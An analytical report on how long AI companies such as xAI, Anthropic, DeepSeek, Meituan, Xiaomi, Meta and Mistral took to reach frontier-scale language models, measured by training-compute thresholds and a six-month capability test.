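By then xAI had raised at least $12 billion in two rounds of $6 billion, one in May 2024 and one announced later. Musk's other businesses also helped. Hetzner writes that xAI took AI chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, and Musk's social network, X, supplied data and a ready audience.

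Six months before Grok-3, the best published model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok-3 without its reasoning mode scored 75.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 65.0% for Claude, and 52.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 16.0%. With reasoning on, Grok-3 reached about 85% on GPQA, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives 80% for the next best model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Some of xAI's other headline numbers are less comparable. For example, xAI got its score of 93.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition by having the model answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. But an early version of Grok-3 also led Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, so the evidence for Grok-3's lead doesn't come only from xAI's own tests.

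xAI's entry time is therefore 23 months from incorporation, or 19 from the announcement.

### How xAI lost its place and came back

xAI's smallest lag up to early 2026 came with Grok 4 in July 2025, which was one month behind the trend line. Epoch AI puts the cost of training that model at about $490 million. That was a small part of the company's spending. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, cites internal documents showing that xAI spent $7.8 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2025, about 16 times the cost of the run. Most of the money went on chips and data centres.

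The next releases added little to Grok 4's abilities. Zou describes Grok 4 Fast as a cheaper model with similar performance, and Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, as improving style and emotional intelligence while keeping Grok 4's reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the early research, left the company in July 2025. On the scale Artificial Analysis was using by July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model scoring above 50 in early June.

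SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. The investor Tunguz, who read SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, while the Starlink satellite service made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that the filing also showed Anthropic, a direct competitor, was renting computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) under a contract that runs to May 2029.

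In *The Moonshot*, an essay on how other countries might build frontier AI, Leicht (2026) took the deal as a sign that xAI saw no business case for being second-best. A more optimistic reading is that SpaceX had found a very profitable use for spare chips. Morningstar calculates from a deleted passage in the filing that SpaceX could earn back its investment in less than a month, because it had built two clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure can hardly include the chips. Colossus had 100,000 chips and needed about 150 megawatts, so even at $20,000 each, the chips alone would cost $13 million per megawatt. The rent is still more than twice what the AI business lost in 2025, and SpaceX evidently kept enough computing power to continue training models.

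Leicht wrote in June, and by 9 July SpaceX had released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with the coding company Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the July scale of the Artificial Analysis index. No model had reached 51 on that scale before GPT-5.4 in March, so Grok 4.5's lag was at most four months, and it passes the capability test. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, the date of SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reports that Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same index and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5. John Belton, a fund manager whom Axios interviewed, still didn't think SpaceX or Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

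Musk promised that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three or four weeks and "exceed all current models". When asked in November how its unreleased successor, Grok 4.8, compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He thought Grok 5 should pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months, but gave no test results to support this. Opus 5.5 was only seven weeks old at the time, so a model could be worse than it and still be well within the six-month limit.

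xAI's return counts as a restart. It took a year from Grok 4 to Grok 4.5, and by November the company had also rewritten much of its training software with help from Starlink's engineers. A new entrant would have had no cluster, no earlier models and no satellite business to pay for a year of catching up.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had more relevant experience than those of the other start-ups. They left OpenAI and started the company in early 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several of his co-founders had worked on GPT-3. They announced the company in May 2021 and released the first Claude in March 2023, about 26 months after founding it.

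That first Claude probably qualifies as near the frontier under the six-month rule, which only required it to match the best model of September 2022, roughly of the GPT-3.5 generation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on the same day as Claude, was much better. Claude 2, from July 2023, is a safer choice. xAI's comparison table from November 2023 lists it at 88% on GSM8K, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5, and also shows it ahead on MMLU and HumanEval. Using Claude 2 gives an entry time of about 30 months.

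Anthropic first took the top score on the ECI with Claude 3 Opus, about three years after the company was founded. Epoch AI's index dates the model to the end of February 2024, though Anthropic released it publicly on 4 March. The model also passes the 10^25 test, with an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI inferred this estimate from benchmark scores and says the compute was similar to GPT-4's.

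Anthropic was slower partly because it started earlier, in 2021. Few groups had published usable software for very large training runs by then, and there was no open-weight model of GPT-3's size to learn from until 2022. Investors had also not yet seen from ChatGPT how much money such models could make. The three start-ups founded in 2023 had these advantages from the beginning.

Anthropic's costs at entry were also far lower than they would be now. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which is about a ninetyfold rise in the annual rate. In September 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which was about nine times that year's spending but would cover only about five weeks at the 2026 rate.

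### DeepSeek

DeepSeek was the fastest of the five, counting from its founding. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade Chinese shares. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, announced a general AI laboratory in April 2023 and set up DeepSeek as a separate company that July. DeepSeek released its first models in November 2023. It released V3, its first model to pass the capability test, in December 2024, 17 months after its founding and 20 months after the announcement.

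DeepSeek's 17 months do not include High-Flyer's earlier work. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, and its engineers had learned to run them as one machine. DeepSeek took at least 26 months counting from the restrictions, when the chips were already in place. The later start date is still the right one for measuring a start-up's entry time, but a company hoping to match the 17 months would do well to start with a large cluster and people who know how to use it.

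V3's compute is easy to check, because DeepSeek published the details. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is almost the same. Its estimate for R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025, is 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the AI Act's threshold. R1 also falls just short of the looser test of a tenth of the largest known run, since its total is 8% of the estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

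Yet R1 was less than two months behind the frontier's trend line when it came out. Four weeks later, xAI launched Grok-3, which took about 115 times as much compute to train as R1. That comparison probably makes DeepSeek look too good, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok-3 as inefficient for its size. The same essay guesses that OpenAI's o1 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times R1's total, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for further training.

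R1 is the clearest case of a model that passes the capability test and fails the compute test, though an imperfect one, because V3 fails even the capability test on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek's costs were also higher than the headlines suggested. The company put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research and trial runs. Epoch AI's essay also calls many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

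To explain how DeepSeek got so close to the leaders with so little compute, the essay considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of their compute might keep up. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of their models. DeepSeek did make improvements of its own, including a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long texts. But the leaders can adopt such methods as soon as DeepSeek publishes them, and they have more compute for experiments. Copying is slow, because even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately would need about three months to train a model with it.

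Distillation helps a poorer laboratory more. The essay tentatively estimates that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese start-up, MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while researchers have used only about four billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. If the accusations are right, these companies were fast partly because American companies sold access to their best models, and the American companies could stop selling it.

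### Moonshot and Z.ai

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023, the same month Musk incorporated xAI. He had studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon. At Carnegie Mellon, he and Zihang Dai, who later became one of xAI's founding researchers, wrote two well-known papers on language models. Moonshot launched its Kimi chatbot in October 2023, and Alibaba led an investment of about $1 billion in the company in early 2024.

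Moonshot took much longer than xAI. Kimi K2.5 passed OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, but other American companies had released better models since o3, so it is unclear whether K2.5 was within six months of the frontier. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was five months behind, which gives an entry time of 37 months. If K2.5 qualifies, the entry time is 34 months.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) calls it the largest open-source model so far and reports that one independent ranking, from Arena.AI, put it first in the world. K3 brought Moonshot much more attention than K2.6 had, but the two models' lags on the ECI were about the same.

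Z.ai took the longest. Researchers from Tsinghua founded it as Zhipu in 2019, a year before GPT-3, and it released its first very large model, GLM-130B, in August 2022. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4, released in January 2024, took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, three times the compute DeepSeek used for R1 a year later. By that estimate, Z.ai passed the 10^25 test about four and a half years after its founding.

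GLM-4 was still not a frontier-scale model by the capability test. No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 on the ECI until May 2024, so in January GLM-4 was still behind GPT-4, which was then ten months old. A regulator who looked only at compute would have noticed Z.ai in January 2024 and missed DeepSeek a year later, although DeepSeek's model was much closer to the best model of its time.

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a three-month-old OpenAI model on the Artificial Analysis index and passes the test easily. An earlier model in the series may also have passed, so Z.ai's entry time is at most seven years. Counting from 2019 is also somewhat unfair to the company, which can't have been trying to match GPT-4 then. Counting from GLM-130B gives just under four years.

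Money had probably been the main constraint. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's essay. By mid-2026 Z.ai could raise far more. Gordon reports that its market value at times passed $127 billion, although its revenue the year before was $106 million. Its shares then fell by 40% in two days after Moonshot released K3.

### Staying near the frontier

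Anthropic is the only one of the five with a long record near the frontier. Up to early 2026 it was never more than about seven months behind the trend line, and it fell that far behind only just before a release. In July 2026 it led the Artificial Analysis index, and in November its Fable 5.2 appears to have been one of the two highest-scoring models on the ECI.

DeepSeek lost its place within the year. No Chinese model passed o3 on the ECI until January 2026, so by mid-October 2025, nine months after R1, DeepSeek's best model was more than six months behind. At the end of April 2026, it was eight points behind the leader on the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index. xAI fell back over roughly the same period and returned with SpaceX's money. Moonshot and Z.ai arrived too recently to tell whether they will last.

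Keeping up with the leading developers costs more than catching up to them, because they keep spending more. A company that enters with $433 million of compute a year will need a larger budget to stay close. Anthropic could pay for the increase because its revenue grew, and xAI could because Musk moved it into a richer company. DeepSeek released its best models for free and had a hedge fund's backing. That backing was enough to build V3 and R1 but so far hasn't been enough to keep up.

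### Entry times compared

The table shows the number of months from each starting date to the first large model and to the first model that passes each test. The figures for the Chinese companies and those counted from Anthropic's founding are less certain than those for xAI.

| Start-up and starting date | First large model | More than 10^25 FLOP | Six-month capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, incorporation (March 2023) | 8 (Grok-1) | 17 (Grok-2) | 23 (Grok-3) |
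| xAI, announcement (July 2023) | 4 | 13 | 19 |
| Anthropic, founding (early 2021) | 26 (Claude) | 37 (Claude 3 Opus) | 30 (Claude 2) |
| Anthropic, announcement (May 2021) | 22 | 33 | 26 |
| DeepSeek, announcement (April 2023) | 7 | Not passed with R1 | 20 (V3) |
| DeepSeek, founding (July 2023) | 4 | Not passed with R1 | 17 (V3) |
| Moonshot, founding (March 2023) | 7 (Kimi) | No estimate | 37 (Kimi K2.6) |
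| Z.ai, founding (2019) | About 38 (GLM-130B) | About 55 (GLM-4) | About 84 (GLM-5.2) |

The median time from founding to passing the capability test is 30 months. Counting the doubtful cases (Grok-2, the first Claude and Kimi K2.5) as passes lowers it to 26. Either way, only two of the five companies passed within 24 months. Because the sample includes only companies that succeeded, a start-up chosen before its outcome was known should be expected to take longer, if it passes at all.

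### What the successful start-ups had in common

Nearly all of these start-ups needed several attempts to reach the frontier. xAI released Grok-1, Grok-1.5 and Grok-2 before Grok-3, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each released weaker models for at least a year first. The one possible exception is Anthropic, whose first Claude came out after two years of unreleased work. If one training run takes five months or more to prepare and complete, needing two or three explains much of the 17 to 37 months that four of the five start-ups took.

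Each company also had backers willing to pay for chips long before it had much revenue. These were a billionaire, a hedge fund, Amazon, Alibaba and, in Z.ai's case, eventually stock market investors. The sums varied widely. xAI had raised at least $12 billion by the time of Grok-3, while Anthropic's compute bill for all of 2023 was less than half a billion dollars.

The importance of experience is harder to assess. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, most of xAI's first team from Google and DeepMind, and the founders of Moonshot and Z.ai from university research on language. DeepSeek is the exception, since Liang had run a trading firm and has said he hired mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities. But his engineers knew how to operate thousands of chips, which may matter more than having worked at a famous laboratory.

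Money and experienced people may not be enough. In 2023, Inflection AI had a DeepMind co-founder as chief executive and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, but it later stopped trying to build frontier models.

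## Established companies that began training their own models

Established companies have so far not been quicker to enter than start-ups, even though they can pay for chips and engineers out of their existing business instead of raising money first. The phone maker Xiaomi took about three years to build a model near the frontier. The food-delivery company Meituan had trained a very large model after three years, but it scored well behind the leaders in independent tests. Amazon and Microsoft own far more chips than Xiaomi or Meituan, but neither had clearly reached the frontier by mid-2026. Meta needed only ten months, but it was restarting a programme that had once kept up with the leaders.

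### When Meituan started

Meituan, which handles roughly 70% of China's food deliveries, bought the start-up Light Years Beyond in June 2023. Meituan co-founder Wang Huiwen had set it up to train large models. *China's Overlooked AI Model Makers* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) gives the price as $233.7 million in cash, plus about $50.7 million of debt. Wang had pledged $50 million to build "China's OpenAI" before he stepped back for health reasons, according to Caixin's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025). A Reuters report in The Standard also dates Meituan's model team, LongCat, to 2023, without giving a month.

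Outsiders saw little of this work for two years. In March 2025 the chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors that Meituan was going on the offensive in AI and had already spent "billions" of yuan on GPUs, according to the technology blog Wombatech. Meituan released its first large public model, LongCat-Flash, on 1 September 2025, and LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The entry time therefore looks very different from the two starting dates:

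| Starting date | Months to LongCat-Flash | Months to LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of Light Years Beyond (June 2023) | 27 | 36 |
| Spending announced to investors (March 2025) | 6 | 15 |

The 2023 date is correct. Wang was describing money that Meituan had already spent, and according to Caixin's summary, employees were using LongCat for coding and meetings by early 2025, so a working model existed before the announcement. Dolphin Research's notes on a later investor call also report that Meituan had invested heavily in AI equipment and staff since early 2023. One online profile, *Meituan LongCat*, gives 2025 as the laboratory's founding year, but that is probably the year of its first public model.

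Meituan could easily afford the attempt. Tech Buzz China cites an October 2025 report that put Meituan's total AI investment at around 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), or some 3% of its 2024 revenue. Meituan lost more than twice that amount in 2025, 23.4 billion yuan, mostly in a price war over deliveries, according to Yicai's *Meituan Founder Vows AI Offensive After China’s Delivery Price War*. It also bought shares in Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Moonshot, so it didn't depend entirely on its own team.

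### How much compute LongCat took

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for an average token. Meituan trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days:

6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is almost exactly what DeepSeek used for V3 nine months earlier. Meituan claimed only that LongCat-Flash was comparable to the best non-reasoning models, a year after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview, so LongCat-Flash was very likely more than six months behind the frontier.

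LongCat-2.0 is about three times as large by compute. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the page that accompanies the model's files, gives about 48 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and more than 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The result just reaches the AI Act's threshold. 王's *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* reports 30 trillion tokens instead, which would put the model just below it, at 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference is legally relevant but is little indication of how good the model is. GPT-4 used about twice as much compute three years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about fifty times LongCat-2.0's total.

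The number of chips makes the project sound bigger than it was. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips and that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, each chip performed at most

1.0 × 10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^6 × 86,400) ≈ 5.8 × 10^13 operations a second

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about seven times as many. The cluster therefore did the work of about 7,000 H100s, fewer than half the number that xAI used for Grok-2 in 2024. The training run is still an achievement for a company without access to the best American chips, since Meituan also reports that it finished without an unrecoverable failure.

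Nobody outside Meituan has confirmed which chips it used to train its model. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, notes that the company named no supplier but did mention Huawei's software for communication between chips. Outsiders can test the model but have to take Meituan's word about the hardware (The Next Web, *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*).

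### Meituan's claims and the independent scores

Meituan says that LongCat-2.0 performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released in February 2026. If that were right, the model would be about four months behind and would pass the capability test. These are four of the ten results that Meituan published:

| Test (scores in %) | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
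|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

LongCat-2.0 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on three of the ten tests and loses on seven. Meituan tested its own model but took many of the competitors' scores from their developers' reports, so the test conditions varied. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, adds that one of the tests is Meituan's own and that the table leaves out every other open-weight model, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

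Independent results are much lower. LLMBase's *2.0* and Opper's *LongCat 2.0*, which both copy data from Artificial Analysis, give LongCat-2.0 78% on GPQA, a science test. That is 11 points below Meituan's figure. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 80% by early 2025, according to the comparison xAI published with Grok-3. LongCat-2.0 was designed for coding, so judging it on one science test is harsh, but its overall score is also poor. LLMBase gives it 33.5 on the Intelligence Index, with data that seem to date from July 2026, when Z.ai and Meta each had 51 and Anthropic led with 60.

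Opper's later copy gives only 19.7, but the GPQA and coding scores are the same in both copies, so the drop almost certainly comes from a harder version of the index. The index had reached version 5.0 by November, according to Raschka (2026).

A rough comparison through other models suggests that LongCat-2.0 fails the six-month test. In April 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. The leaders had passed K2.6's level on the ECI in November 2025. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scores 26 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, and LongCat-2.0 scores 19.7 on what appears to be the same version. If LongCat-2.0 is weaker than a model that was level with the leaders of November, it was more than seven months behind at the end of June. The comparison mixes two indices, so the exact gap is uncertain.

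Counting from the release date may also overstate Meituan's lag by two months. A model that closely resembled LongCat-2.0 ran anonymously on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, from late April under the name Owl Alpha. Nugraha collected comments from its users, who disagreed sharply. One had run 3.6 billion tokens through it and found it very good at making a plan and sticking to it, though not as clever as the frontier models. Another thought it was worse than much older models.

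Meituan released LongCat-2.5 on 2 November 2026. It has the same total and active parameter counts as its predecessor and can also process images, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). Meituan's own results place it between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several common tests, 秦 (2026) reports in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*. A model that good would probably pass the six-month test, which would give Meituan an entry time of 41 months from June 2023. However, Meituan's figures for LongCat-2.0 differed from independent ones, so it is better to wait for outside scores.

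Meituan may not mind being somewhat behind. Wang Xing told investors in August 2026 that Meituan's models would support its main business, and that the company wouldn't become a "token factory". A model that helps restaurants with their accounts doesn't have to match the world's best. But Meituan is still trying to reach the frontier, or at best has only just reached it.

### Xiaomi

Xiaomi formed its large-model team in April 2023, the same month DeepSeek's founder announced his lab. It already had an AI group, which began with computer vision in 2016 and had more than 3,000 people by August 2023. Its first public language models were small enough to run on a phone. Xiaomi released its first very large model, MiMo-V2-Flash, in December 2025, 32 months after forming the team. The model has 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active.

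Progress was then very fast. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) gives these scores on its index in March 2026, and the April figures are from the list of open-weight launches that Artificial Analysis published at the end of that month:

| Model | Release | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 41 | Kimi K2.5: 47 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | 49 | GLM-5: 50 |
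| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 54 | Kimi K2.6: 54, GPT-5.5: 60 |

Artificial Analysis ran these tests itself, so the scores don't depend on Xiaomi's claims. Kimi K2.6 passed the capability test with a lag of five months. MiMo-V2.5-Pro came out in the same week with the same score, so it reasonably counts as a pass too, which gives Xiaomi an entry time of 36 months. MiMo-V2-Pro may have passed a month earlier.

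Xiaomi's pass is less secure than it looked in April. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists Xiaomi's model at 26 on version 4.3 of the index, four points below a mid-range Anthropic model released two months earlier. The Anthropic model is too recent for this gap to overturn the pass, but the gap suggests that the older version of the index overrated Xiaomi's model.

Dating Xiaomi's entry from a famous hire would also be misleading. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek-V2, confirmed in November 2025 that she had joined the MiMo team. Tech Buzz China reports that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, was said to have recruited her personally, with pay of about 10 million yuan. Counting from that month gives an entry time of five months. But Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash only a month later, so most of the work on it must have been finished by November. She may well have sped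 up the later models, but the team she joined had existed for two and a half years.

Xiaomi, like DeepSeek, seems to have come close to the frontier with little compute, at least at first. MiMo-V2-Flash has 15 billion active parameters, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 110 trillion training tokens, which is three times as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. Xiaomi's budget has since grown. In May 2026, Lei said that the company would invest 60 billion yuan in AI over three years, or nearly $3 billion a year. Anthropic spent more than three times that yearly amount on compute in a single quarter of 2026.

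### Companies that trained a model but did not arrive

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, was among the first companies outside the technology industry to train a large language model from scratch. It published BloombergGPT in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The model had 50 billion parameters, and Bloomberg trained it on about 570 billion tokens, roughly half of them from financial documents:

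6 × (5 × 10^10) × (5.7 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

BloombergGPT was a GPT-3-like model by Cottier's definition, published 34 months after GPT-3. GPT-4 had used more than a hundred times as much compute. Researchers later tested GPT-4 on some of the same financial tasks, and it beat BloombergGPT on several, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specially for finance. That removed much of the reason to build a larger successor, and Bloomberg didn't go on to train a frontier model. BloombergGPT is evidence that a rich company with good data can train one respectable model and still be nowhere near the frontier. It would be harsh to call it a failed entry, though, since Bloomberg probably never meant to compete with OpenAI.

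Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote, did something similar two years later. In June 2025 it released dots.llm1, an open-weight model with 142 billion parameters (14 billion active), trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold and about a five-hundredth of what xAI had used for Grok-3 that February. Xiaohongshu compared the model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was then nine months old and had not been a frontier model even when it was new. dots.llm1 performed well for its compute, but it fails both the compute tests and the capability test. The team's start date is too uncertain to give even a minimum entry time.

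Epoch AI estimates that the oil company Aramco's model, Metabrain, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, slightly more than LongCat-2.0, although Epoch labels the figure low-precision. Aramco built Metabrain for its own industry, and it hasn't featured among the leading general-purpose models. Passing a fixed compute threshold evidently takes money and a competent engineering team, and several companies with no AI business have both. Of these five companies, only Xiaomi has independent scores that put it near the frontier.

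### Meta's restart

Meta had trained large models since OPT-175B in 2022, and in July 2024 its Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model. Meta then fell behind, and the first two Llama 4 models had a disappointing reception when it released them in April 2025. Meta had also entered an unreleased version, tuned for conversation, in the Chatbot Arena ranking, where it did far better than the version people could download.

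In February 2026, Meta's best model was still Llama 4, which was 19.5 months behind Epoch AI's ECI trend line. The line had therefore passed Llama 4's level in about July 2024, so the model was already about nine months behind when it came out. A larger version, Behemoth, was still in training at that point. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of its training compute was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Llama 3.1 405B's but only about a ninth of Grok-3's. Meta postponed Behemoth and then reorganised its AI work around a new team.

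In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new laboratory. Meta also offered very high pay to researchers at OpenAI, Google and other competitors. The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was two months behind the leaders on the ECI, so it passes the six-month test. The restart took ten months counting from the Scale AI deal, or a year counting from Llama 4.

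A lack of chips can't explain why Meta fell behind. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 20% to 30% between them at the end of 2025, and all three were ahead of Meta at the time. In 2025 Meta mainly changed its people and how it organised them, and its next model was much better. One case can't prove that these changes caused the improvement, especially as Meta also kept adding chips. But it suggests that a big company with plenty of compute can fall behind through poor decisions, and can recover fairly quickly by spending money.

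Meta's ten-month restart is a poor guide for newcomers because Meta could build on its earlier programme. Its stake in Scale AI alone cost about ten times Meituan's total investment in AI by late 2025. xAI, backed by SpaceX's resources, took about a year to recover. Both restarts were much shorter than any of the first entries, even DeepSeek's, which took 17 months.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon announced its Titan models in April 2023, replaced them with the Nova family in December 2024, and followed with Nova 2 a year later. Microsoft started its own programme in earnest in March 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI's chief executive, and most of his staff. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, the first large model it trained entirely in-house under him.

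Microsoft said it had used about 15,000 H100s to train MAI-1-preview, as many as xAI had used for Grok-2 a year earlier. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips reach the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks, so the model very likely passed it. But the model wasn't close to the frontier, and it entered the user rankings at LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in thirteenth place.

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft's absence is more informative, because Epoch AI had reviewed all of its recent releases but had not examined Amazon's as thoroughly. Both companies are also missing from Artificial Analysis' April and July 2026 lists of laboratories with a score above 50. Those lists are imperfect evidence, because the July one also omits Google, and a model could score below 50 and still be less than six months behind.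 Still, these sources contain no good evidence that either company had passed the capability test by July 2026. Both are therefore censored cases, Amazon at 39 months after it announced Titan and Microsoft at 28 months after it hired Suleyman.

Their slow progress probably has more to do with incentives than ability. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each could sell its customers a leading model without building one. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also restricted its own work on general AI until the two companies revised it in October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the big cloud companies may have used up to 5% of the world's AI computing power to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which left fewer chips for training competing models. Meituan and Xiaomi had far fewer chips, but their partnerships were weaker or nonexistent, so they had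 more reason to build their own models.

### Models built on another company's weights

A company can offer a strong model much sooner if it starts from one that somebody else has trained. Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers, released Composer 2 in March 2026 after training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on programming tasks. Kimi K2.5's weights had been public for only two months. Measured like the other cases, Cursor's "entry" could have taken two months from the day it downloaded the weights.

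That number doesn't measure entry, because Cursor started from a model it could download. Moonshot had spent almost three years building the team, the software and the series of models that led to that model, Kimi K2.5. Counting Composer 2 would count Moonshot's work twice and make entry look very easy. Epoch AI likewise doesn't list adapted copies of Llama 3.1 405B as separate models, and its projections of the number of large models include only those that involve a new training run.

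The rule is less obvious when the further training is extensive. A product like Composer 2 could pass the European Commission's one-third test and legally count as its maker's own model. That still wouldn't show that the company could pretrain a frontier-scale model, which is the stage for which Meituan needed 50,000 chips. The company would also depend on other developers continuing to publish their best weights, which they may stop doing at any time.

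Starting from an existing model isn't always a shortcut of this kind. Meituan built LongCat-Flash by enlarging a half-size model, which gave better results than starting with random weights. LongCat-Flash counts as Meituan's own work because the company had also trained the smaller model. Distillation is harder to classify, since a company that trains on the answers of a competitor's model gains some of that model's ability without using its weights. Such models count as entries here if the company did its own pretraining, because excluding them would require knowing where every developer got its data, which few disclose.

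Xiaomi explicitly considered whether to build its own foundation model or borrow one. Its president, Lu Weibing, said in June 2026 that without its own model, Xiaomi couldn't fully control the features it wanted to build into its phones and cars. Cursor decided it could do without its own foundation model, at least at first. A few months later, it helped SpaceX train Grok 4.5. That model counts as frontier-scale, but as part of xAI's restart rather than as an entry by Cursor.

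## National and publicly funded projects

Governments have announced many AI models, but there is no good evidence that a state-run project had produced a frontier-scale model by the end of 2026. Mistral, a private company that the French government treats as a national champion, produced one in July 2024, 15 months after its founding, and then fell behind. Most of the other projects were far too small to reach the frontier, and several weren't trying to. Their backers mainly wanted a model that works well in their own language, or one that a foreign government can't switch off.

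### Mistral's fast start

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model. They raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. Their first model, released in September, had only 7 billion parameters. In December they released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that roughly matched GPT-3.5.

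Mistral Large followed in February 2024. Mistral claimed it was second only to GPT-4 among models that developers could pay to use, but GPT-4 was already 11 months old, so Mistral Large fails the six-month test. Mistral Large 2 came out in July 2024 and was 4.6 months behind Epoch AI's trend line, so it passes. That gives Mistral an entry time of 15 months, two fewer than DeepSeek. Mistral had raised about €1.1 billion by then, roughly a tenth of what xAI raised before Grok-3.

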